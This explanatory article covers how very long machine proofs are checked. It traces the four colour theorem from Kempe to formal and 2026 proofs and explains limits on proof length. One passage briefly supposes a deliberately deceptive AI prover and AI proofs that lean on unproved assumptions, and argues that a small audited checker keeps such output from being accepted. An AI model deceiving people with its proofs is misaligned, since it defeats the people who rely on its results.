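# Machine proofs too large for humans to read, and what counts as a checkable justification

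## What is the problem with a proof too large for a human to read?

A mathematical proof derives a theorem from accepted assumptions by steps that any competent reader should be able to confirm. For most of the history of mathematics, people tested a proof by reading it and looking for gaps. This became harder in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours suffice for any map, and AI systems are now making it harder still. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's AI model Claude, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about prime numbers. The proof is roughly 17 million lines of code, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes it as more than any human could digest.

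Suppose someone builds a bot that only proves theorems about formal systems, and these systems are so large that nobody can keep all the axioms and definitions in mind, let alone what follows from them. After running for a week, the bot outputs a one-page theorem with a proof that fills a hard disk. The bot may well be a neural network, in which case nobody can say how it found the proof. Should anyone believe the theorem?

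It matters a great deal that the bot supplies the proof, because others can test a proof on a disk whatever they think of the bot. If the bot only output "true", the only reason to believe it would be its record on earlier theorems, the same sort of reason people have for trusting a good weather forecaster.

Discussions of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI systems, include an example similar to the bot. The forum post *An Analogy for Interpretability* imagines a tiny program that beats any opponent at a game by searching the whole tree of possible moves. Anyone can read the program, but the tree is too large to take in, and the post argues that interpreting the program's play would somehow require fitting the entire tree into a person's brain. People who receive the bot's proof are better off, because a formal proof can be tested without fitting it into anyone's brain.

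### Steps that a machine can test

A formal system is a precise language with fixed axioms and fixed rules, in which a machine can test each step. A formal proof is an argument in such a system with nothing left out: every line is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by one of the rules. The most familiar rule is modus ponens, which allows a step from "if P, then Q" and "P" to "Q". Here is a complete formal proof in three lines, in a toy system that has the first two lines as axioms:

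1. If 12 is divisible by 4, then 12 is even. (axiom)
2. 12 is divisible by 4. (axiom)
3. 12 is even. (from lines 1 and 2, by modus ponens)

A program can check line 3 just by comparing strings of symbols, without using any facts about divisibility. It confirms that line 1 has the form "if A, then B", that line 2 matches A character for character, and that line 3 matches B. If lines 2 and 3 were swapped, the proof would go from "12 is even" to "12 is divisible by 4". Both sentences would still be true, but the program would reject the step because line 2 would match B instead of A. The rejection would be correct, since the same reasoning would lead from "14 is even" to the false conclusion that 14 is divisible by 4.

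The program that makes these comparisons is a checker. A prover, such as the bot, is the program or AI system that searches for the proof. A proof assistant, such as Lean, Isabelle or Rocq (formerly Coq), is software in which people write formal proofs and run a checker on them. Adam Marblestone, a board member of the organisation that develops Lean, stresses in the magazine Asterisk that a proof assistant can check whether a finished proof is correct but cannot necessarily come up with one.

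Formal proofs are longer than human ones because they can't skip steps. Where a mathematician writes "clearly", a formal proof may need twenty steps. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) calls the ratio of a formal proof's length to the human proof's length the "de Bruijn factor". Its author suspects that the factor is very large in theoretical computer science, and that this is why so few theorems from that field exist in Lean.

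"Too large to read" describes a particular written proof. The theorem may have another proof that can be read in an evening, and the same argument may be readable on paper but unreadable in its formal version. With the bot, there is no paper version to read instead.

### How large is too large?

People reach three limits as proofs grow, and the first is working memory. Paulson (2023), in *The concept of proof within the context of machine mathematics*, discusses two ideals of proof that Rodrigo Ochigame took up from the philosopher Ian Hacking. In one, the reader grasps the whole proof at once, and in the other, the reader checks it line by line. Paulson, a computer scientist who has worked on proof assistants for decades, admits that he seldom feels able to grasp a proof whole, so doing so can hardly be a condition for believing a theorem. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs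 to more than 100 pages, and readers get through such a proof one lemma (an intermediate result) at a time, remembering what each lemma states but not how it was proved.

A human lifetime is a harder limit. A reader who tests one step a second, day and night, needs about 32 years for a billion steps, or 95 years at eight hours a day. That pace is optimistic. *Truth Without Comprehension* (2025) treats 1,000 steps an hour as generous, and at that rate a billion steps take 114 years without sleep.

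Formal proofs of nearly this size exist. The Kepler conjecture is about the densest way to stack equal spheres. Thomas Hales's argument for it fits into a few hundred printed pages, while the formal version from his Flyspeck project has about half a million lines of code, which expand to hundreds of millions of elementary steps when the checker runs. *Truth Without Comprehension* puts the reading time at centuries. That is right for someone who reads during working hours, since 500 million steps at 1,000 an hour would take 250 years of 2,000 hours each. It is somewhat high for nonstop reading, which would take about 57 years.

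Mathematicians could share the work of reading a proof too long for one person to finish in a lifetime. If a thousand people split a billion steps evenly, each would read a million, which would take 1,000 hours, or about half a working year. But they would make mistakes. Suppose each reader misjudges one step in 100,000. This figure is invented, and the real rate is probably higher. Then 10,000 of the billion judgments would be wrong, and missing a single bad step is enough to ruin a proof. Having a second team read everything would help, but its readers would get tired in the same places and may miss the same errors.

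Referees faced a milder form of this problem with Hales's original proof of 1998, which came with 3 gigabytes of computer results. Quanta Magazine recounts that twelve mathematicians analysed it for years before they announced that they were 99% certain of it. A proof is surveyable if a human mathematician can go through it and check it, and these twelve fell just short of doing that. There is no point in humans trying to check the bot's proof, so it will go unchecked unless a machine does it.

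### Finding a proof and checking it

Passing the job to a machine helps because the checker doesn't have to be as capable as the bot. Finding a proof and checking one are very different tasks. To factor 8,051, for example, someone has to try one candidate after another, but confirming the answer 83 × 97 takes a single multiplication.

The gap is far wider with proofs. Suppose a prover has ten plausible moves at each step and the proof takes fifty steps. A blind search then has 10<sup>50</sup> possible sequences to try, while the checker has fifty steps to test. Doubling the length of the proof would square the number of sequences, to 10<sup>100</sup>, but only double the number of tests.

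Good provers guide their search with neural networks, which learn to guess which moves look promising. Many of the guesses are bad, but this is tolerable because a checker can reject them. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which reached silver-medal standard on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024, relied on a checker even in training. According to Marblestone, DeepMind had too few proofs in Lean to learn from, so it used a version of its language model Gemini to translate ordinary written proofs into Lean. The model sometimes hallucinated, but DeepMind could run its output through Lean and keep only the valid proofs.

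An untrusted prover can therefore deliver a trustworthy result. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) argues that when AI models work without supervision, people need to trust only the checker, which is deliberately small so that they can audit it, and not the model's reasoning. The paper adds the condition that the proof must not rely on unproved assumptions. Proofs by AI models sometimes do, and the remedy is to have the checker list every axiom that a proof uses. A careless or even deliberately deceptive prover can waste a lot of computing time, but it cannot get a false statement accepted unless the checker or the axioms are faulty.

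### What the recipient still wants to know

Suppose the checker accepts the bot's proof. Someone assessing the theorem has three questions: is every step valid, is this the statement we asked about, and why is it true? The physics paper *On Rare Nonresonant Regions and Subdiffusive Transport* (2026) separates these questions when discussing future machine proofs in its field. It says that formal checking can give exceptionally strong assurance that a theorem follows from its formal assumptions, but does not guarantee a faithful translation of the original claim and is even further from providing a physical understanding of the result.

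Most of the practical precautions concern validity, which is what the proof checker tests. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard posted in November 2026. Does the statement in Lean mean the same as the one mathematicians write in words? Can Lean compile the files? Do they really prove that statement? And does the proof depend on a bug in the kernel, the small part of Lean that alone decides whether to accept a proof? The first question is about meaning, the other three are about validity, and none is about why the theorem holds.

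A valid proof is of little use if it proves the wrong theorem. Suppose that people want the bot to prove Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Their formal definition of a prime rules out divisors between 1 and the number's square root but mistakenly allows the square root itself, so 4, 9 and 25 count as primes. The bot may then find a valid proof of a weaker claim than Goldbach's, and the checker will accept it because it tests only the proof, not whether the formal statement matches what people intended. A formal statement is faithful if it means the same as the original question, and a person has to read it to judge that.

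Fortunately, a theorem's statement is usually much shorter than its proof. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem. Most people could not audit its proof, but its statement fits on a line: no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy a<sup>n</sup> + b<sup>n</sup> = c<sup>n</sup> when n is a whole number greater than 2. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) compared the lengths of proofs and statements in a collection of ten machine proofs that OpenAI published in Lean. The proof files total about 21.6 million bytes and the statement files about 57,000, a ratio of 379 to 1. The longest statement would fill perhaps four printed pages. The ratio measures length, not difficulty, so judging the statements may be harder than it suggests. People can still do it, but according to the same paper, OpenAI's own records state that no human expert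 in the relevant field had done so for these results.

A proof short enough to read may still not explain why its theorem is true. In the Wolfram Institute's *Who Can Understand the Proof?*, Stephen Wolfram returns to a machine-found proof that a single short axiom is enough to generate all of Boolean algebra, the algebra of true and false. He printed it in 2002 on two pages, in 4-point type. A reader could check every line and still find the proof alien, as Wolfram does. He concedes that for many purposes this does not matter, because people can use a theorem without knowing why it holds.

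Great length makes the problem worse because people usually deal with it by summarizing, and *Truth Without Comprehension* points out that a summary may omit steps on which the proof's validity depends. It also suggests, as a plausible guess rather than a measurement, that proofs by AI systems are harder to summarize than earlier giant proofs were. The physics paper is more hopeful, suggesting that people could isolate manageable pieces of a long argument and rederive them by familiar methods, perhaps with help from AI systems.

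Understanding a proof can be useful beyond the theorem itself. The forum post *verification and transparency*, which is about software, describes verification as a process in which a user names one property of a system and a program tries to prove or disprove it. Transparency, in the post's sense, makes many properties easier for people to establish, including ones nobody had thought to ask about. A checked proof that nobody understands is verification in this sense, and it settles one statement. The four colour theorem has been in roughly that position for half a century. Cook (2026) observes in *A 50-year-old computer-assisted proof* that everyone is satisfied the theorem is true, but there is still no proof that shows a reader why four colours are enough.

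## How was the four colour theorem proved and checked?

The four colour theorem states that any flat map can be coloured with four colours so that no two countries sharing a stretch of border have the same colour. Each country must be a single connected piece, and countries that touch only at a point may share a colour. Francis Guthrie came upon the question in 1852 while colouring the counties of England. *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem* (Wilson, 2016) traces the problem's history from there to the computer-assisted proof.

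The question soon reached Augustus De Morgan, a mathematician in London, who proved that five countries cannot all border one another. Appel and Haken recall in their account of the problem that many amateurs rediscovered this proof and mistook it for a proof that four colours are enough. But a map can need a given number of colours without having that many mutual neighbours. For example, if one country sits inside a ring of five others, the ring needs three colours and the middle country needs a fourth, yet no four of the six countries all border one another. De Morgan's result doesn't rule out a map that needs five colours in a similar way.

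### Kempe's smallest counterexample

The argument is easier to follow if each country becomes a point, called a vertex, and a line, called an edge, joins any two vertices whose countries share a border. The task is then to colour the vertices so that every edge joins two different colours. The degree of a vertex is the number of edges that end there, which is the number of neighbours its country has. Adding edges can only make colouring harder, so it is enough to consider triangulations, drawings in which every region has three sides.

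In 1879 Alfred Kempe, a barrister, published what he took to be a proof. He supposed that some graphs of this kind need a fifth colour, and considered one with as few vertices as possible. Any smaller graph of this kind then needs at most four colours. He removed a vertex from this smallest counterexample, coloured the rest with four colours, and tried to put the vertex back. If the vertex can always be put back without using a fifth colour, the counterexample needs only four colours, which is a contradiction, so the theorem is true.

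Removing a vertex with few neighbours works best, and Euler's formula guarantees that one exists. Thomas's *An update on the Four-Color Theorem* gives the short derivation. A connected drawing with V vertices, E edges and R regions, counting the outside as a region, satisfies V + R = E + 2. Each region has at least three sides and each edge borders at most two regions, so 3R ≤ 2E. Together these give E ≤ 3V − 6. The degrees of all the vertices add up to 2E, because each edge is counted twice, and 2E is at most 6V − 12. The average degree is therefore below 6, so some vertex has at most five neighbours.

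If the removed vertex has three neighbours or fewer, they use at most three colours, so the fourth is free. Four neighbours may use all four colours. Suppose the northern neighbour is red, the eastern one blue, the southern one green and the western one yellow. The northern neighbour and all the vertices that can be reached from it along paths of only red and green vertices form a Kempe chain. Swapping red and green throughout the chain keeps the colouring valid, because every vertex next to the chain is blue or yellow. If the southern neighbour is not in the chain, the swap turns the northern one green and leaves the southern one green, so red is free for the removed vertex.

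If the southern neighbour is in the chain, the swap doesn't help, because the northern and southern neighbours just exchange colours. In that case, a path of red and green vertices connects them, and together with the missing vertex it forms a closed loop that separates the eastern neighbour from the western one. The chain of blue and yellow vertices that starts at the eastern neighbour cannot cross this loop, so it cannot reach the western neighbour. Swapping blue and yellow in that chain turns the eastern neighbour yellow, leaves the western one yellow, and frees blue for the missing vertex.

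### Why the swap fails at five neighbours

For the case of five neighbours, Kempe used two swaps at once. Suppose the neighbours a, b, c, d and e, in circular order, are coloured red, blue, green, blue and yellow. If a single swap starting from a or e frees a colour, nothing more is needed. Otherwise, a red-green path joins a to c, and a green-yellow path joins c to e.

Kempe reasoned that the path from a to c separates b from d and e, so he could swap the colours on the blue and yellow chain at b and turn b yellow. Likewise, he reasoned, the path from c to e separates d from a and b, so he could swap the colours on the blue and red chain at d and turn d red. That would leave none of the five neighbours blue, so the missing vertex could be coloured blue.

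Either swap is fine by itself. But the fences may cross, because both contain green vertices, and the swap at b can then turn some yellow vertices of the other fence blue. That leaves a gap through which the chain at d may reach a. If both swaps happen at once, a yellow vertex in one chain and an adjacent red vertex in the other can both turn blue. Percy Heawood pointed out the mistake in 1890 and salvaged a proof that five colours are enough. Repeated swaps are still just as hard to control. Inoue, Kawarabayashi and colleagues warn in *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations* (2026) that one swap disturbs the chains of other colour pairs, so several swaps can have a chaotic result.

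Kempe's false proof stood for 11 years. *Some instructive mathematical errors* (2021) reports that another false proof, published by Peter Guthrie Tait in 1880, also lasted 11 years. Mathematicians missed the errors even though both proofs were surveyable.

### Unavoidable sets and discharging

Mathematicians kept using Kempe's strategy despite the mistake in his proof. A configuration is a small piece of a triangulation, together with the degrees of its vertices in the whole graph. A set of configurations is unavoidable if every triangulation contains at least one of them. A configuration is reducible if it cannot occur in a smallest counterexample, because any four-colouring of the rest could be turned into a four-colouring of the whole. If every configuration in an unavoidable set is reducible, there is no smallest counterexample and the theorem follows.

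Kempe's unavoidable set consisted of single vertices of degree 5 or less. Only the vertex of degree 5 could not be shown to be reducible, so his successors had to replace it with larger configurations. To show that a set of these is unavoidable, the German mathematician Heinrich Heesch invented a method that Wolfgang Haken later named discharging.

Each vertex of degree k starts with a charge of 6 − k, so vertices of degree 5 have charge 1, those of degree 6 have 0, and those of degree 7 have −1. A triangulation with V vertices has 3V − 6 edges, so the charges add up to 6V − 2(3V − 6) = 12, however large the graph is. Moving charge between vertices doesn't change this total, so at least one vertex must end up with positive charge. If that can happen only near certain configurations, those configurations form an unavoidable set.

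Wilson works through an example that goes back to Paul Wernicke in 1904. Vertices of degree 4 or less are already reducible, so we can assume that every vertex has degree 5 or more. Wernicke claimed that some vertex of degree 5 must then have a neighbour of degree 5 or 6. If there were no such pair, every vertex of degree 5 would have five neighbours of degree 7 or more, and it could give each of them a fifth of its charge.

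- A vertex of degree 5 ends with 0, and one of degree 6 stays at 0.
- A vertex of degree 7 starts at −1 and needs at least six neighbours of degree 5 to become positive. Its seven neighbours form a ring, so two of those six would be adjacent, which the assumption excludes.
- A vertex of degree 8 starts at −2 and receives at most 8/5, so it stays negative. Vertices of higher degree fall even further short.

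No vertex has positive charge, yet the charges add up to 12, which is a contradiction. Wernicke's two pairs are therefore unavoidable. They are not reducible, however, so they don't prove the theorem. Different rules for moving charge yield different unavoidable sets, and the hard part was to find rules whose set contains only reducible configurations.

### What the computer tested

In 1913, George Birkhoff proved that a larger configuration, the Birkhoff diamond, is reducible. It consists of four vertices of degree 5, arranged as two triangles with a common edge, and six vertices form a ring around it. If a smallest counterexample contained the diamond, four colours would suffice for the graph without it. Any such colouring would give the ring one of 31 patterns, up to renaming the colours. Sixteen of these extend directly to the diamond, and Kempe swaps outside the diamond can turn each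 of the other fifteen into one that does.

A program can do the same for larger configurations. It lists all colourings of the ring and marks those that extend to the inside. Then it checks whether each unmarked colouring has a swap that must lead to a marked one, whatever the rest of the graph looks like. If so, it marks that colouring too, and repeats the process in rounds. Inoue and colleagues explain that the program needs only one fact about the rest of the graph, the one Kempe used: a chain of two colours cannot cross a chain of the other two. If every colouring ends up marked, the configuration is called D-reducible. If a round marks nothing new before then, the test fails.

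A configuration that fails this test may still be reducible in another way. A mathematician can replace the configuration with something smaller instead of deleting it, which limits the colourings that the ring can start with. Configurations that pass this more flexible test are called C-reducible.

For each configuration, the computer tests whether every colouring that the surroundings may impose on the ring either extends to the configuration or can be changed into one that does. It does not test whether the configuration itself can be coloured with four colours, as people sometimes say. That already follows by assumption, because each configuration is smaller than the smallest counterexample.

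Checking a configuration takes more work the longer its ring is, since each additional vertex roughly triples the number of colourings. According to Wilson, a ring of 6 has 31 colourings, a ring of 10 has 2,461 and a ring of 14 has 199,291. A ring of 18 has more than 16 million. The blog post *the four color theorem* (2009) remarks that checking even one configuration by hand seems impossible, so the number of configurations is not the main obstacle. Appel and Haken estimated that a person working 40 hours a week would need about five years to check the computer's output for one of the harder configurations.

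Heesch had argued since the 1940s that an unavoidable set of reducible configurations existed, perhaps with ten thousand members. In the 1960s Karl Dürre wrote a program for him that tested D-reducibility. The program played a part in a failed attempt at a proof in 1971. Yoshio Shimamoto, who ran the computer centre at Brookhaven National Laboratory, showed that the whole theorem would follow if one particular configuration with a ring of 14 were D-reducible. Heesch recognised it from his list of D-reducible configurations, but Shimamoto asked for a new test, which ran for 26 hours and showed that the configuration was not D-reducible. By then rumours of a proof had spread.

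### What Appel and Haken did in 1976

Kenneth Appel, a logician with programming experience, joined Haken at the University of Illinois in 1972. Others were collecting reducible configurations, hoping to assemble an unavoidable set from them. Appel and Haken instead looked first for an unavoidable set of configurations that were likely to be reducible, and left most of the time-consuming reducibility tests until later. Heesch had identified three features that no known reducible configuration had, so they could quickly discard candidates that had any of them.

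At first a program carried out the discharging as well, and by 1975 it was finding strategies that surprised its authors. But late that year they needed to change its structure, and they decided that it would be easier to drop the program and do the discharging by hand. The final proof therefore divides as follows:

- By hand, they devised 487 discharging rules and analysed about 10,000 neighbourhoods of vertices with positive charge. This part was to show that the set is unavoidable.
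- By computer, they tested more than 2,000 configurations for reducibility, which took about 1,200 hours on three machines. If a test ran longer than 90 minutes on one model, or 30 on a faster one, they gave up on that configuration and looked for a replacement.

Their families helped with the checking. Appel's daughter Laurel went through 700 pages of detailed working and found about 800 mistakes, most of them typing errors. She corrected all but fifty herself, and repairing the rest took five days. Haken found this reassuring, because he and Appel could easily replace a configuration that turned out not to be reducible. The ease of replacement is a good reason to expect that errors can be repaired once someone finds them.

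The two referees divided the proof between them. Jean Mayer checked the discharging argument, with Appel available to answer questions. Frank Allaire, who was close to a proof of his own, checked the reducibility part. Appel and Haken report that a person could check the discharging in a couple of months, but nobody could verify the reducibility results by hand, so the referees checked those with an independent program.

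The published counts of configurations differ, mainly because the list kept shrinking. The preprint of July 1976 had 1,936. Appel and Haken then noticed that some configurations appeared twice and that others contained smaller ones from the same list, making the larger ones redundant. Removing these left 1,482 in the version published in 1977, and they later got down to 1,405. *Some instructive mathematical errors* gives 1,834 without specifying the version. That number falls between the preprint's count and the published one, so it may come from an intermediate list, but that is a guess. John Steinberger, in *An Unavoidable Set of D-Reducible Configurations* (2009), gives 1,476. None of these differences affects the theorem, since an unavoidable set remains unavoidable if it contains unnecessary configurations.

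### The doubts about the handwritten part

When Haken presented the proof in Toronto in the summer of 1976, the audience applauded politely. Many mathematicians disliked having to trust more than a thousand hours of computing, though the first notable mistake turned up in the part of the proof that people could read. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko later based an argument about what counts as a proof on this reliance on computing.

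In the early 1980s rumours spread that the proof contained a serious error. Wilson traces them to Ulrich Schmidt, a German student who checked part of the discharging and found a mistake that took Haken two weeks to correct. The proof also contained a wrongly drawn configuration and some misprints. Appel and Haken explained the matter in a 1986 article, and in 1989 they published a book of more than 700 pages with all known errors corrected. Nobody has found a significant error since.

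That record is encouraging only to the extent that people checked the proof. In the 1986 article, which Thomas quotes, Appel and Haken wrote that a reader faced 50 pages of text and diagrams, 85 pages with almost 2,500 more diagrams, and 400 pages of microfiche. The mathematicians Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Thomas tried to read the proof in 1993 and gave up within about a week.

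In *The Four-Colour Theorem* (1994, revised for publication in 1997), Robertson, Sanders and colleagues explain why they wrote a new proof instead of checking Appel and Haken's. Checking the reducibility part would have required a lot of programming and entering some 1,400 graphs by hand. They thought that relying on a computer might be a necessary evil. The discharging part disturbed them more, because it was extraordinarily complicated and, as far as they knew, nobody had independently checked all of it. They decided that writing their own proof would be easier and more fun.

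It took them a year. Their unavoidable set has 633 configurations and their discharging procedure has 32 rules. The procedure never requires checking more than two steps away from a vertex with excess charge, so they avoided a complication that had troubled Appel and Haken, whose configurations could wrap around and meet themselves.

Robertson and colleagues made the proof easier to trust by giving more of the work to the computer. Their most useful change was to write out the discharging part so formally that a computer could check it in a few minutes, although a patient person could still do so in a few months. They also published the programs and data, so anyone could repeat both halves of the proof.

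A reader still had to accept that the programs did what the paper claimed, and that the paper's reasoning correctly connected their output to the theorem. A *Letter to Mathematical Intelligencer* (1986), filed under the initials of the computer scientist John McCarthy, had already proposed aiming instead for a single run of one program, together with a proof that the theorem is true if the program's answer is yes. A proof-checking program could then check that proof too.

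### Gonthier's formal proof

Georges Gonthier, a French computer scientist, turned the argument of Robertson and colleagues into a formal proof of about 60,000 lines in Coq (now Rocq). Wilson dates the result to September 2004, though many accounts give 2005. Gonthier first had to define in the formal language what a map is and what it means to colour it with four colours. He also had to prove facts that people read off a picture, such as that a closed loop separates east from west, because a proof checker cannot use the picture.

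Writing out every step of the reducibility tests, for every ring colouring of 633 configurations, would have produced an extremely long proof. Gonthier could avoid this because Coq's formal language is also a programming language. He wrote the test as a program in that language and proved that whenever the program returns yes for a configuration, the configuration is reducible. Coq then only had to run the program on each configuration. Its kernel can do this computation itself and use the result as a step in the proof.

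So the calculation was no longer a separate exercise whose result someone copied into a paper. If the program had contained a mistake that let an irreducible configuration through, Gonthier could not have proved the program correct. Coq also checked the discharging argument, which had worried Robertson and colleagues most. Readers still had to trust Coq, the computer that ran it, and Gonthier's definitions, but this is far less to trust than 400 pages of microfiche.

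Gonthier's work confirms the theorem using the 1997 argument, so it doesn't certify the proof that Appel and Haken published. Their proof may well be correct in every detail, but after 2004 there was little reason to spend months checking it.

### The proof of 2026

A constructive proof of the theorem also gives a method for colouring graphs, but the 1997 method is slow. It finds and removes one reducible configuration, colours the rest of the graph in the same way, and then puts the configuration back using Kempe swaps. Each round removes only a few vertices but may require going through the whole graph, so a graph with n vertices takes about n rounds of about n steps each, or n<sup>2</sup> steps in total.

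In March 2026 six mathematicians and computer scientists posted a proof that allows a much faster method of colouring graphs. Quanta Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* traces it to a 2015 conversation between two of them, Ken-ichi Kawarabayashi and Mikkel Thorup. They wanted to remove many configurations at once, which is possible only if the graph has many that don't touch.

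The older proofs do not show this, because they guarantee a reducible configuration only near leftover positive charge, and the total charge is always 12. A triangulation with a million vertices may have degree 6 everywhere except at twelve vertices of degree 5. All the charge then starts at those twelve vertices, and the rest of the graph is "flat", meaning that every vertex has six neighbours and no charge. Inoue and colleagues proved that flat regions contain reducible configurations too. Their theorem is that the number of separate places where a triangulation can be simplified grows in proportion to its size. Each place has either a reducible configuration or a short loop along which the graph can be split.

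For this they needed 8,202 configurations, all of them D-reducible. The set includes the 2,822 that Steinberger had already used to prove the four colour theorem with D-reducible configurations alone. Any colouring of a D-reducible configuration's ring can be extended to the whole configuration, after colour swaps if necessary. C-reducible configurations would not work here because they require control over the ring's starting colours, and while many configurations are still to be put back, a swap made for one can spoil the ring colouring of another.

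| Proof | Configurations | Discharging rules | Longest ring | Steps to colour n vertices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appel and Haken, 1977 | 1,482 | 487 | 14 | n<sup>4</sup> |
| Robertson and colleagues, 1997 | 633 | 32 | 14 | n<sup>2</sup> |
| Inoue and colleagues, 2026 | 8,202 | 42 (Steinberger's) | 18 | n log n |

The new method removes a fixed fraction of the vertices at once, colours the smaller graph in the same way, and puts the removed configurations back without colours. It then picks one of the three ways to split the four colours into two pairs, and tosses a coin for each chain to decide whether to swap its colours. Whenever a ring gets a colouring that extends inwards, the method colours the configuration inside it.

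No ring is more than 25 good swaps away from such a colouring. A ring of 18 meets at most 18 chains, so a random swap is good for it with a probability of at least 1 in 3 × 2<sup>18</sup>, or about 1 in 786,000. The probability of 25 good swaps in a row is then at least about 1 in 10<sup>147</sup>. This is tiny, but it does not depend on the number of vertices, n. The number of swaps needed therefore grows only like log n, and each swap takes about n steps. Because the graph shrinks by a fixed fraction each time, the total also stays around n log n steps. There is also a version that uses no randomness.

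For a million vertices, n<sup>2</sup> is a trillion, while n log<sub>2</sub> n is about 20 million. These figures ignore constant factors, and the constant guaranteed by the proof is enormous. The bound of 1 in 10<sup>147</sup> is a worst case that is enough for the proof, not an estimate of how often swaps succeed in practice.

The proof also showed that planar graphs, which can be drawn without crossing edges, can be simplified almost anywhere, not only in the few places with positive charge. Large flat regions also exist on other surfaces, such as the doughnut-shaped torus. Quanta Magazine reports that the team is now trying to prove colouring theorems for such surfaces but still faces some obstacles. Carsten Thomassen, a member of the team, would still like a proof without a computer that explains why four colours suffice.

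As of its revision of 5 October 2026, the 2026 proof had no formal version. Inoue and colleagues published C++ programs that ran for a couple of hours on a 256-core machine. The programs had to sort more than 2<sup>100</sup> possible neighbourhoods into groups to cover them all. People are supposed to read the argument and the code, and leave only the execution to a computer. The researchers also asked Google's AI model Gemini to check their work, but they note that this does not guarantee correctness.

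They give two reasons for not supplying a formal proof. A proof assistant would need an accepted formal account of C++ and the libraries they used, and the computation is much larger than the one Gonthier ran inside Coq. Gonthier avoided the first problem by writing his program in Coq's own language, but a computation of this size needs a language as fast as C++. The four colour theorem doesn't depend on the new computation, because Gonthier's proof already establishes it. But the new claim about how many reducible configurations there are, and with it the guarantee for the faster method, still depends on people having read the programs correctly.

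## Why are some proofs so long?

Some proofs are long only because nobody has found a shorter one. The proof of the four colour theorem published in 1977 used 1,482 configurations, and one published in 1997 used 633. No one has shown that every proof of the theorem needs a long list of cases. Other theorems have no short proof in a given formal system.

A single example shows that a theorem has a short proof, but showing that it has none requires ruling out every short text. A system with 50 symbols has about 10<sup>1699</sup> texts of 1,000 symbols, which is far too many to try. Lower bounds on proof length therefore come from arguments about the system as a whole.

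### No computable limit

A theory is undecidable if no program can determine, for every sentence in its language, whether that sentence is a theorem. Arithmetic is undecidable, essentially because it can express claims of the form "this program eventually stops", and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide all such claims.

In an undecidable theory, no computable function of a theorem's length limits the length of its shortest proof. Suppose there were such a function f, so that every theorem with n symbols had a proof with at most f(n) symbols. Then the following program would decide the theory:

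1. Count the symbols in the given sentence and compute f(n).
2. List every text with at most f(n) symbols.
3. Run the checker on each text, and answer "theorem" if it accepts one as a proof of the sentence.
4. If the list runs out, answer "not a theorem".

The last answer would be correct because f guarantees that any theorem has a proof on the list. The program would be hopelessly slow, but it would always finish with the right answer. No program can do that for an undecidable theory, so f doesn't exist.

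This holds for any computable f, including 2<sup>n</sup> and functions that grow far faster. Each of them fails for infinitely many theorems, since a program could handle a finite number of exceptions by listing them. For any computable rate of growth that is at least linear, *What If Turing Had Preceded Gödel?* (2024) constructs a family of theorems whose shortest proofs grow at about that rate.

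The argument doesn't show whether any theorem that mathematicians care about is among the bad cases. It also doesn't apply to decidable theories. For example, a truth table with 2<sup>n</sup> rows settles any formula of propositional logic with n variables, so proofs there never need to be more than roughly exponential in length, though that can still be far too long to write down.

### Shorter proofs from stronger axioms

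Kurt Gödel announced in 1936 that moving to a stronger system can shorten some proofs enormously. Take Peano arithmetic, the standard formal system for whole numbers, and assume that it is consistent. Like Gödel's better-known unprovable sentence, the following one refers to itself:

*This sentence has no proof in Peano arithmetic with fewer than 10<sup>10<sup>100</sup></sup> symbols.*

Suppose the sentence had a proof below the length limit. Checking that proof line by line inside Peano arithmetic would refute the sentence. Peano arithmetic would then both prove and refute the same sentence, so it would be inconsistent. Assuming Peano arithmetic is consistent, the sentence has no short proof and is therefore true. It does have a long proof, which checks every text below the limit and confirms that none proves the sentence.

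The argument in the last paragraph is short. It assumes only one thing that Peano arithmetic cannot prove, namely that Peano arithmetic is consistent. If we add this as an axiom, the argument becomes a formal proof of manageable length.

The effect also occurs with sentences that don't mention their own proofs. *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (2016) considers the claim that a theory has no proof of a contradiction with n symbols or fewer. Harvey Friedman proved that any proof of this claim within the theory has at least n<sup>ε</sup> symbols, for some fixed ε greater than zero. A system that can prove the theory consistent can prove the claim by substituting n into the general statement, which takes about log n symbols. If n is 10<sup>100</sup> and ε is 1/2 (chosen for illustration), the theory's own proof has at least 10<sup>50</sup> symbols, while n takes only 333 binary digits to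 write.

In *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*, Saitou and Noguchi (2026) used Lean to check a more general theorem by Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski. Let T be a theory and σ a possible new axiom. If T together with "not σ" is undecidable, then adding σ to T shortens some proofs by more than any computable function chosen in advance.

Once σ is an axiom, every sentence of the form "σ or φ" has a proof barely longer than the sentence itself. In T alone, "σ or φ" is a theorem exactly when φ follows from T and "not σ". If a computable function limited how much longer the proofs in T could be, the same search program could decide which sentences φ follow from T and "not σ". But we assumed that no program can decide this.

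No sound system whose axioms a program can list is strong enough to avoid long proofs. *Propositional proof systems and fast consistency provers* (2020) shows that for any such system S, there is another theory whose finite consistency statements have proofs in S, but no computable function limits how long those proofs are.

Using a stronger system doesn't always make proofs much shorter. *Hilbert's Program Then and Now* discusses results of Caldon and Ignjatović on primitive recursive arithmetic, a weak system for reasoning about finite computations. Extending induction to statements of the form "there is a number such that..." shortens some proofs by more than an exponential factor, but some richer systems that also cover sets of numbers shorten proofs only a little further.

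### Boolos's curious inference

Gödel's sentence is about proofs, and one might suspect that this is where the trouble comes from. In *A Curious Inference* (1987), the philosopher George Boolos gave an example that doesn't mention proofs at all. It has five premises, three of which define a function f on the positive whole numbers:

- f(n, 1) = 2
- f(1, x + 1) = f(1, x) + 2
- f(n + 1, x + 1) = f(n, f(n + 1, x))
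- The number 1 has the property D.
- If x has the property D, so does x + 1.

The conclusion is that f(5, 5) has the property D. This is obvious to anyone who knows how counting works, since f(5, 5) is a whole number and D passes from 1 to 2, from 2 to 3, and so on.

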